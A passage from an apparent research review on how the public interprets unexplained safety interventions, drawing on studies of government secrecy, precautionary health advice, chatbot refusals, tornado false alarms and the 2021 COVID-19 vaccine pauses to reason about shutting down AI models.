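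The reason that a government gives for its secrecy also matters. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes an experiment that randomly varied this reason. Respondents generally disliked secret talks, but found them more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely. They were less accepting when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. An information hazard is a form of sensitive information, so it is the kind of reason that people accept. Outside the experiment, though, a government that wants to avoid criticism can also cite sensitive information.

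People may also forgive secrecy when things turn out well. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* reports three survey experiments on covert action that varied whether the government had kept its involvement secret from the American public. Respondents cared more about the outcome than about the secrecy. Anyone who withdraws an AI model can't count on the same forgiveness, because under the prevention paradox they have no visible success to point to.

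*Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes research by Victoria Parker and colleagues on claims that information about topics such as COVID-19 had been censored. Such claims polarized people's perceptions by ideology. If a politician says that the government is hiding the truth about an AI system, supporters and opponents may interpret the claim differently, even if neither group had a view on the system beforehand.

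### Silence that nobody notices

Under the unraveling result, buyers or voters should treat silence as the worst possible news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game similar to the earlier example of governments with evidence of strength 1 to 5. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can show it to a receiver or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more the higher the guess is, and the receiver earns more the closer it is to the truth.

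Senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the numbers they couldn't see. On average, senders predicted this accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected. Those with weak evidence withheld it partly because they correctly expected receivers not to be skeptical enough.

Jin and colleagues found this gullibility when people did not get repeated feedback. The public seldom gets such feedback on secret decisions, so the worked example probably overstates how much silence reduces trust.

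This can be reconciled with the crash experiments, where blacked-out text makes it obvious that something has been withheld. In the disclosure game, people have to notice that something is missing and then work out why. A government that announces a shutdown in one bland sentence may therefore attract less suspicion than one that publishes forty pages with half the lines blacked out, even though the second has told the public much more.

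### Precautions against phone masts

These experiments all concern information, but the inference that an AI system is dangerous starts from an action, the shutdown itself. The best evidence on that inference comes from research on mobile phones, because many health authorities took precautions against their radiation without convincing evidence that it was harmful.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, set out two rival predictions. Precautions might make people feel safer by increasing their trust in the authorities, or people might take them as a cue that the risk is real.

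Their first experiment used 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read that an international commission considered current exposure limits adequate. Some participants read nothing else about protection. Others also read about one of three precautions: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local communities' demands to keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how threatened they felt by "electrosmog," a popular name for the electromagnetic fields around such devices.

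People who read about a precaution felt more threatened, and which precaution they read about made little difference. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large less than one time in a hundred. The effect was still small, with the precaution texts accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, as calculated from the published test statistic.

These texts resemble an unexplained safety intervention because they mention a "precautionary" approach but describe no evidence of harm. Wiedemann and Schütz also gave half the participants something closer to a reason, a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. This sentence had no detectable effect, whether or not a precaution followed. The researchers suspected that it was too weak. Only about 30 participants read each combination of texts,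 so the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

In the second experiment, 84 people read either the basic text or a version in which local authorities, "for precautionary reasons," wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. The rise in felt threat was not statistically significant, but trust that the authorities were protecting public health fell significantly. This result surprised people because officials often propose public participation to build trust, though it has not replicated well. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006), in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, repeated the research with a larger sample of 639 people at two Swiss universities. Precautions again increased concern but had no effect on trust.

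*When precaution creates misunderstandings* extended the work to nine countries. Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, then pooled the available experiments, comparing groups whose texts differed only in the precautionary advice. The advice raised perceived risk by 0.14 standard deviations for mobile phones and 0.18 for masts. The estimate for electromagnetic fields in general was 0.15, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

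People do infer danger from precautions, but a single mild one raises their worry only slightly. With an effect of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who read the advice will be more worried than one who did not about 55 percent of the time, against 50 percent if the advice did nothing. Böhmert's own experiments also found no rise in anxiety after reading such advice, and no increase in symptoms among people who falsely believed that an antenna was exposing them to radiation.

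Böhmert tested whether either of two explanations for the advice would calm readers. Telling them that the advice was for people who were concerned and wanted to reduce their exposure did not change perceived risk. Explaining why the measures work made people rate the risk of going without them clearly higher. In another experiment that Böhmert reviews, Barnett and colleagues (2008) varied whether the stated reason for the advice was scientific uncertainty or public concern, and found no difference. But Böhmert calculates that their experiment had only a 10 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size usual in this field, so its null result is very weak evidence that the stated reason has no effect.

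Nothing in this research suggests that an agency can calm people by explaining itself, and one explanation increased fear. This fits the worked example, where an explained shutdown leaves the observer much more worried than an unexplained one.

The effect might be larger for AI than for mobile phones, because a company that withdraws a profitable model gives up revenue, which makes the action a stronger signal. Advice to use a headset costs the authority nothing and leaves the phone on sale. But everyone in an experiment reads the text, and many people outside one may never see it. When Barnett and colleagues surveyed the British public in 2004, four years after the government issued a leaflet of advice on mobile phones, fewer than a third of people recognized the recommendations. An AI restriction that only specialists hear about cannot frighten the general public, even if it would frighten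 them in an experiment.

### Candor about vaccines

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest experiments on how openness can move two of the outcomes in opposite directions. They tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines on representative samples totaling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some messages were vague and reassuring, while others openly described either favorable or unfavorable features of a vaccine.

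Openness about unfavorable features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did no better at persuading people to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Judging openness only by its effect on acceptance would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it only by its effect on trust.

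An AI regulator faces a different trade-off. Health authorities want people to accept the vaccine, so describing its drawbacks goes against their interest, and people tend to believe such admissions. A regulator that publishes alarming test results after shutting down a model is defending its own decision, so its disclosure is less convincing unless outsiders can check the results. An AI company that reports a flaw in its own model is closer to the health authorities' position, although some readers will suspect it of advertising the model's power.

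The fall in acceptance would also be less of a problem for the regulator, who wants people to be more wary of a system if it really is dangerous. The vaccine experiments suggest that frank disclosure could increase both wariness and trust, both of which an honest regulator would want. The field data on the vaccine pauses matter because the experiments can't show how people respond when an authority actually stops something.

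### The resentment of losing something

An intervention can also annoy people by taking something away from them. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for resistance to a felt loss of freedom. Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, argued that people who lose an option they thought was theirs will want it more and try to get it back.

A product ban in Florida shows how this could work against the danger inference. In the early 1970s, Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. Michael Mazis and colleagues compared shoppers there with shoppers in Tampa, where the detergents were still on sale. The Miami shoppers rated the banned type as more effective than the Tampa shoppers did. The cities may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that a public reason does not prevent reactance, since the purpose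 of the ban was known. Users who lose an AI model might similarly come to remember it as better than it was, and as harmless.

Whether people resist a restriction may depend on how final it looks. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told participants that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Compared with a comparison group, participants viewed the new limits more favorably when they believed the limits would definitely take effect, and less favorably when there was still some chance that the limits would not pass.

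A suspension "for safety" with no reason and no end date is in the second category. Nobody knows what would bring the system back, so users have a strong incentive to complain. Stating a condition for lifting the suspension, such as a fix confirmed by an independent tester, might reduce the resentment even if the evidence stayed secret, but no experiment on AI has tested this.

De Fine Licht and colleagues found that careful reasons can help people accept how a decision was made, even when it was made behind closed doors. The finding is relevant here too, but it comes from invented stories about decisions in schools, and it concerns only acceptance of the procedure. Someone can accept the procedure and still be angry about the result, or accept both and still doubt that there was any danger.

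### Chatbots that refuse, and warnings about them

The AI intervention that most people have experienced is a refusal, in which a chatbot declines a user's request, sometimes without giving a reason.

Joel Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several styles of refusal in two studies, one on requests beyond a chatbot's technical abilities and the other on requests that its policies ruled out. People found short refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked refusals that steered them toward something else. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants judge responses to a range of requests. Answers that gave general information but left out the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

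These results agree with the work on reactance, and the practical lesson for companies seems to be that people resent a bare "no" but will put up with a partial answer. The results concern how users feel about a response, and neither team set out to learn whether a refusal made people think that the topic, or AI in general, was more dangerous. A user who asks about a chemical and gets no answer might conclude that the chemical is hazardous, that the model knows something frightening, or that the company is overcautious, and these studies can't show which.

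Research on warnings comes somewhat closer to AI risk. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that a developer or user can prompt such systems to persuade or manipulate, and that the systems may present information selectively. The warning reduced opinion change by about half.

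In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This detail added almost nothing to the warning's effect. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the specific one reduced it by 3.5. Both estimates have a margin of more than three points either way, so the detail could still have a modest benefit.

People became warier of one behavior, but their trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. If that pattern holds for larger interventions, a shutdown attributed to a specific flaw, such as one that helps people break into computer networks, might raise fear of that flaw without changing other fears about AI. If a shutdown is unexplained, people cannot confine their worry to one flaw. This is an extrapolation, because Orchinik and Rand measured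 trust in AI, not how dangerous people thought it was.

The warnings in both experiments also disclosed the chatbot's motive. After a shutdown, people wonder about the motive of whoever ordered it, but neither experiment varied what participants knew about the source of the warning.

Repeated warnings could have a larger effect. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems in their conversations, such as overconfidence or flattery, and explained each one. After two weeks, nearly all of them said they were more aware of potential harms from AI, although their behavior did not clearly change. The study is weak evidence on belief in AI risk because it was small and relied on users to report their own awareness of a problem that the tool kept pointing out. It is useful mainly as a reminder that people can say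 they are more worried without changing their behavior.

### The experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly varied the explanation given for a real AI intervention and then measured belief in AI risk. No one seems to have tested how people react when they learn that a company withheld a model because it was too dangerous, either. Claims that such announcements frighten the public, or that the public dismisses them as marketing, are based on analogy.

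In a simple experiment, a control group would read nothing about an intervention, while the other participants would read that a government had suspended a named AI model. Researchers would randomly assign those participants to get no reason, the words "national security," or a summary of the test results behind the decision. Everyone would then answer separate questions about misuse, loss of human control, trust in the government and support for regulation. Another version could keep the reason the same and vary whether a company or a government had acted.

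The harder part of comparing explanations is recruiting enough people. The effects of redactions and precautions in this literature are around 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers need about 700 people per group, or 2,800 for the four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups. Different explanations for the same action may differ by much less. If the true gap between a bare label and a full reason were 0.05 standard deviations, each group would need about 6,300 people. That may be why existing studies provide so little evidence about which reasons work.

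It is even harder to detect whether a missing explanation affects Democrats and Republicans differently. To detect a difference of 0.15 between the two effects, researchers would need about four times as many people as they would to detect an overall effect of that size. A survey of a thousand people, the usual size of a news poll, would probably miss a difference that small.

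## False alarms in weather and disaster warnings

Most of the evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from storm warnings, because weather agencies issue them often and researchers can compare each one with the weather that followed. An experiment with a single announcement can't show how people respond to repeated false alarms.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory by telling volunteers to expect an electric shock, calling it off, and then threatening them again. Their hearts and skin reacted less to the second threat. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he argued that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible. But his experiments measured fear and did not test whether people would take precautions, because the volunteers could only wait for the shock.

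### Three wrong warnings in four

Forecasters track their errors with the false alarm ratio, the number of warnings that no event followed divided by the total number of warnings. If the US National Weather Service issues 100 tornado warnings and tornadoes follow 25 of them, the ratio is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75. In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) put the agency's actual ratio for 2003 at 0.76.

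The false alarm ratio leaves out tornadoes that struck without a warning. Suppose there were 10 of those, and forecasters had warned of the other 25. If they waited for stronger evidence, they might issue only 60 warnings and be right 20 times. The ratio would improve to 0.67, but they would miss 15 tornadoes instead of 10. Waiting also gives people less notice. Average notice before a tornado fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to 8 in 2015 while the service focused on false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm false alarms do.

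### What tornado warnings do to behavior

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analyzed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other influences such as the tornado's strength and the length of notice. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

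That is a large effect, but the analysis had no data on whether the victims had ignored a warning. Tornadoes may also be harder to see or track in regions with many false alarms, which could itself raise the death rate there.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured behavior more directly. They telephoned 804 people in the weeks after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what each person had done. People in counties with a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher had 18 percent lower odds of having taken any protective action, as calculated from the published coefficient.

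Yet these people had little idea how often their warnings were wrong. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict residents' ratings, and the ratings did not predict whether people took shelter.

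It is odd that a county's false-alarm ratio should change what residents do if they don't perceive it, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. Another reason for caution is that they calculated each county's ratio over three years that included the year of the event. A tornado that followed a warning would therefore have lowered the county's ratio somewhat, and it would also have given residents a more obvious reason to take shelter.

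Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in an imagined warning. By matching answers to the service's records, the researchers also found that these impressions of accuracy partly reflected real experience. (Ripberger and colleagues' 2013 conference abstract under the same title describes a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.) The link between trust and action is the weakest, since people may not do in a real storm what they say they would do in an imagined one.

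Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found almost the reverse. On average, participants thought about 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, when the actual figure for their counties was about 87 percent. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratios. The actual ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a past warning. Unexpectedly, the more false alarms people thought there were, the more likely they were to have taken protective action.

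Lim and colleagues call this puzzling. One simple explanation is that the causation runs the other way. People who take shelter at every siren would remember more false alarms than people who ignore the sirens, because they acted on each one. The survey can't distinguish this from a real benefit of false alarms.

The study was also less likely to detect harm than its size suggests. About 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, and the average county had received only about 13 warnings in five years. With so few warnings, one extra tornado changes a county's false-alarm ratio by 8 points, so the "actual" ratio is a noisy measure of what residents lived through.

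The one finding these studies share is that people are poor at counting false alarms. This weakens the repeated-alarm model, in which an observer keeps a running tally. Residents of tornado country get more practice with false alarms than anyone will get with AI, and they still underestimate the false alarm ratio by half. Trainor and colleagues found that trust in local weather providers predicted the perceived frequency of false alarms better than the actual frequency did. If that holds elsewhere, an actor's reputation may shape how people remember its record as much as the record shapes its reputation.

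### Hurricanes, sirens and a missile that never came

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found no sign that an earlier false alarm was an important reason for people to stay home during a hurricane evacuation, even though evacuating is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement. They studied the South Carolina coast, where officials ordered evacuations in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha in July and Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Residents seem to have judged each storm on what they knew of it and on their own circumstances. However, people can follow a hurricane on television for days, and anyone watching could see that the first order had been reasonable.

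In January 2018, a Hawaii state agency mistakenly sent out an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Researchers found that many people's fear and anxiety lasted for days after officials had said there was no threat, according to UC Irvine (2019). So a false alarm can leave people more afraid, at least for a while. The finding doesn't show whether they would obey the next alert.

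People can also fear a warning without immediately obeying it. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, has had repeated false alarms from its emergency siren. A resident interviewed in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* said that if the siren went off again, she would feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. This is only one interview, but it matches what Lim and colleagues heard from many more people. After a false alarm, 58 percent of their participants said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 55 percent said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Looking for confirmation is sensible when there is time, as with a hurricane two days away, but the delay can be fatal when a tornado is two minutes away.

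### Fewer errors or better explanations

An agency worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore its warnings can issue fewer false alarms or give people more information with each warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 354 students. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted brought a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing.

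If salting costs $1,000 and a freeze without salt costs $5,000, salting pays whenever the chance of freezing is 20 percent or more, because 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. A computer aid that followed this rule exactly gave the best possible advice, yet 64 percent of its recommendations to salt were not followed by a freeze. The same arithmetic applies to any cheap precaution against a large loss. A high false alarm ratio therefore does not prove bad judgment, although it looks that way to someone who sees only the advice.

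The researchers gave some students an aid that issued warnings less often, with a false alarm ratio of 60 percent. This did not significantly improve the students' decisions or their willingness to follow the advice. Other students used the original aid but also saw the probability of freezing each night, and they made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice. The effect on trust was smaller. Across all versions of the aid, average trust was 2.74 on a six-point scale with the probability and 2.49 without it.

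A cry-wolf effect did appear at the extremes, where students whose aid recommended salt almost every night made worse decisions and trusted it less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and said it was the first they knew of from a controlled experiment on weather decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. But the aid that raised the fewest false alarms also failed to recommend salt on many nights when salting was worthwhile. Students trusted it about as much as any other version but followed it least, so trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people will follow advice.

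Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, got a similar result from a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, players could pay 75 tokens for safety or risk losing 100. Paying was the right choice only when the chance of loss rose above 75 percent. That chance changed from round to round but averaged 50 percent, so taking the risk was the sensible default. Different groups received different forecasts.

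| What players saw each round | Paid for safety when it was the better choice | Took the risk when it was the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| A recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| The probability of loss | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A bare recommendation worked well for telling people to carry on as usual, but much less well for telling them to take an unusual precaution, as warnings do. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the cry-wolf effect. In their statistical model, which also covers a version with cheaper safety, each wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would follow the next call to depart from the default. The published coefficients imply a drop of about 9 percent for players who saw only recommendations and about 5 percent for those who saw probabilities. Unlike the instruction "pay," a forecast of "an 80 percent chance of loss" includes the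 possibility that no loss will occur.

Their follow-up experiment is the most relevant to unexplained safety interventions. Some players who received recommendations without probabilities also got a full explanation of how the adviser chose them. The adviser compared the cost of safety with the expected loss and recommended whichever was cheaper. This explanation did little to make up for the missing probability, though each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The result suggests that an AI company can't expect much credit for publishing its general policy on dangerous models if it doesn't say how dangerous it found the model in question.

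Adding detail to a warning does not always make it more effective. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment during real weather in which some people received standard warnings and others received warnings that also described the likely damage. The extra description did not lead more people to change their behavior. Information seems to be useful when it helps people judge how far to rely on a warning, and a description of likely damage does not help with that.

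### When people forgive an error

Forecasters can also explain an alarm after it has proved false. People who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as readily as before, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London. Mackie adds that warnings for a hazard with a high false alarm ratio do become less effective at prompting early action over time. The note only summarizes other research, so it is better evidence of what specialists advise than of how much explanations help.

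Tornado warnings can't be used to test the effect of explaining a false alarm, because the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, or why. People have to judge for themselves. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 percent described a warning with no good basis. A few of them inferred a dishonest motive and said that forecasters had lied, though the agency has very little to gain from a false tornado warning.

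The official definition of a false alarm includes near misses. If a tornado destroys a barn just outside the warned area, the warning is recorded as false, but few people who saw the barn would call it a false alarm. Barnes and colleagues object to this scoring, which probably explains part of the gap between actual and perceived false alarm ratios. It may also explain why the studies disagree, since a region with many close calls can have the same ratio as one with many groundless warnings, and there is no reason to expect their residents to behave alike.

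### From tornadoes to AI

A tornado warning specifies a place, a period and a hazard, and within an hour or so everyone can see whether it was right. Taking shelter doesn't stop the tornado, whereas switching off an AI model may remove the evidence of whether a warning about it was right (the prevention paradox).

For most AI warnings, the false alarm ratio can't be calculated. Suppose companies and governments have issued ten warnings, and events have confirmed one and refuted one, but nobody can settle the other eight. The ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. People's estimates will probably depend on how much they already trust the issuers, since trust affects impressions of the ratio even for tornado warnings, where the actual figure is on record.

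A false tornado warning also doesn't make people doubt that tornadoes are real. They may trust the forecaster less, but they have seen the wreckage on television. Many people have no comparable reason to believe that an AI system could escape human control, so a warning that seems to come to nothing may make them doubt the hazard as well as whoever gave the warning. None of the weather studies could detect doubt about the hazard itself, so the mild results from tornadoes and hurricanes probably understate how much repeated, unexplained AI alarms would reduce belief in the more speculative risks.

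The public may tire less of AI interventions than the casualty and laboratory findings suggest, because those findings concern people who live through dozens of alarms. Members of the public may hear of only a few AI interventions a year, from different companies and governments. Dow and Cutter's evacuees are a closer match because they had one recent false alarm, and they showed little fatigue. But they could see why the alarm was false by watching the storm turn north, while people who hear that a model is off "for safety" have no such event to observe.

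AI warnings differ in how easily they can be checked. If a company claims that a model can find flaws in widely used software, other experts can check fairly quickly by examining the flaws once engineers have repaired them. If it predicts that attacks exploiting such flaws will become common within a year, the public can see a year later whether it was right. The weather findings should apply reasonably well to claims like these. They apply least well to warnings of human extinction, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would be left to confirm that the warning was right.

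Anyone issuing a warning they can't fully explain could still follow forecasters by stating how likely they think the harm is, over what period, and what observation would change their mind, without publishing dangerous details. In the laboratory, stating the probability improved a warning more than slightly reducing false alarms did. But participants could learn over dozens of rounds that the probabilities were reliable. An AI company that announces a 10 percent chance of disaster has no such record, and would have to build one by making smaller predictions that people can check.

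## Vaccine suspensions and public health precautions

A suspended vaccine resembles a suspended AI model more closely than a tornado warning does, because an authority stops a product that millions of people use while the evidence is still thin, and nearly everyone hears about it. When governments suspended two COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, survey teams were already questioning thousands of people a day, so they could measure changes in opinion almost immediately. But officials gave reasons for those suspensions, so the results mostly show how people respond when an authority explains its decision. The closest case of a precaution without evidence of harm is a 1999 statement about mercury in childhood vaccines.

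### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

By April 12, 2021, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's single-shot vaccine. The next day, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing its use. The CDC and FDA (2021) reported six cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after the shot. One had died and another was in critical condition, according to an FDA official quoted in Healio's *CDC, FDA recommend pausing rollout of J&J vaccine* (2021).

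In the statement, the agencies also explained why they would stop a vaccine over fewer than one case per million doses. Heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients, and the agencies wanted time to warn doctors. They listed the symptoms recipients should watch for, said that outside advisers would meet the next day, and promised to answer questions at a briefing within hours. They did not yet know whether the vaccine had caused the clots.

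On April 23 the advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination. About two hours later the agencies lifted the pause and added a warning for women under 50. By then they had confirmed 15 cases among 7.98 million doses, and three women had died, according to The Hospitalist's *Feds lift pause J&J COVID vaccine, add new warning*. The CDC published its account of the review a week later in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021).

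The reported rate had doubled during the pause, from 0.9 to 1.9 cases per million doses. People who heard only that vaccinations had been suspended and then resumed could easily have taken the episode for a false alarm. They would not have known that the figures pointed to a hazard that was probably real but very small, or that four advisers had voted against resuming.

### Confidence in one vaccine and in the others

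The pause badly damaged the reputation of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, compared the polls, including one by YouGov for The Economist that was under way when the pause was announced. In that poll, 52 percent of people who answered before the announcement thought the vaccine was safe, compared with 37 percent of those who answered afterwards. Nearly 60 percent thought the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were safe, about the same as in earlier polls.

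Other events were also hurting the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of 12 studies, mentions that safety concerns at a Baltimore factory had begun in March. Those concerns could explain part of a decline over several weeks, but they are a poor explanation for a 15-point difference within a single poll.

The effect on vaccination in general was tiny by comparison. Reinhart (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension*, analyzed about 1.5 million survey responses from American Facebook users. The share who were vaccinated or willing to be fell by around 1 percentage point for a few days and then recovered, a dip too small for a survey of ordinary size to detect.

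Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) covers 1,143 unvaccinated people who answered questions before the pause and again from April 17 to 19. Their attitudes were stable, with a modest shift in favor of vaccination. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* reached the same result by comparing separate groups surveyed before and after the pause.

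Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, tracked 56,193 unvaccinated Americans day by day. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. The slower rise during the pause suggests that it did not scare many people away. The share probably rose largely because willing people kept getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group.

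*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, estimated that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June, with similar losses for every manufacturer. Kohler modeled how vaccination would have continued without the pause and attributed the shortfall to it. But more than half of American adults had already had a shot and the rollout was slowing anyway, so if the model underestimated that slowing, the 11 million would include people who would have gone unvaccinated without the pause. The surveys show no loss of willingness on that scale, although some people who still called themselves willing may have stopped making appointments.

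A stable average can also hide growing worry among people who were already reluctant. In a Kaiser Family Foundation poll that Jacobson cites, 81 percent of those not yet ready to get vaccinated were worried about serious side effects, up from 70 percent a month earlier. Among women in this group, the share rose from 77 to 92 percent. Some of that increase, too, may have come from less worried people getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

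### "A small number of reports"

The CDC's web page about the pause was less precise than the agencies' statement, referring to "a small number of reports" of clots. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) showed the page to 271 unvaccinated people with neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and to 286 other unvaccinated people, and asked them to guess how many reports there were.

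The agencies paused the vaccine after six cases and one death. In the more skeptical group, 69 percent guessed at least 100 cases and 65 percent guessed at least ten deaths, compared with 47 and 45 percent in the other group. More than 95 percent of people in each group knew why the agencies had paused the vaccine, but many still greatly overestimated the number of cases and deaths.

Mishra and Dexter's survey is some of the best available evidence on what people imagine when an official leaves out a detail. It suggests that a company that reports "some concerning behavior" in an AI model could leave many readers with a far worse picture than the test results would. But no one in the survey saw a version with the real number, so it can't show that the number would have reassured people.

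The wording of survey questions matters. In Mishra and Dexter's study, about three-quarters of participants said the pause had not changed their intention to get a Pfizer or Moderna shot. The study asked people to compare their view with the one they would have held if the pause had never happened, a counterfactual question that Mishra and Dexter consider less likely to exaggerate shifts in belief. Salmon and colleagues asked people directly whether their willingness had changed, and 43 percent of unvaccinated people said that information about the pause made them less willing to take those vaccines, even though hesitancy in the study's daily data did not jump. Asking people "Did the shutdown make you more worried about AI?" would probably overstate the effect in the same way.

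### Europe suspends the AstraZeneca vaccine

A month before the American pause, European governments faced a similar decision with less coordination. By March 10, 2021, the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, knew of 30 cases of clotting among about 5 million people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. The agency said this rate was no higher than in the general population. Even so, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. On March 18 the agency said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of those countries soon resumed using it.

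Because some countries kept using the vaccine, the suspensions formed a natural experiment. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with 9 that did not. It used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in vaccination rates in the first group and subtracts the change over the same weeks in the second. The estimated effect of pausing was a drop of 0.5 percentage points in the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine and 1.5 points in the share with both doses, but neither estimate was statistically significant.

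This is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it sounds. The published significance test implies that the first-dose result is compatible with a fall of roughly 6 points. Supplies were also short, and when demand exceeds supply, some people can lose interest without any dose going unused. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for the number of doses supplied, but that only partly solves the problem. People in countries that kept using the vaccine could also see their neighbors stopping, so the suspensions may have affected them too.

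Surveys of intentions avoid the supply problem. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, used weekly data on more than 35,000 people across the EU. Hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, and most of the effect then disappeared. Hesitancy barely changed among the third of people with the most trust in science, and rose by over 8 points more among those with less trust. Safety fears drove the increase much more than conspiracy beliefs did.

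Carrieri and colleagues also cite findings that demand in Italy shifted from AstraZeneca to Pfizer, and that hesitancy in several Western countries rose partly in response to suspensions elsewhere. This second spillover would make the difference between pausing and non-pausing countries look smaller than the true effect of a pause.

*The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys in the Netherlands from just before and just after the suspension. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change significantly, but trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a 5-point scale. People's willingness to take the AstraZeneca vaccine was 0.7 points lower than their willingness to take COVID-19 vaccines in general.

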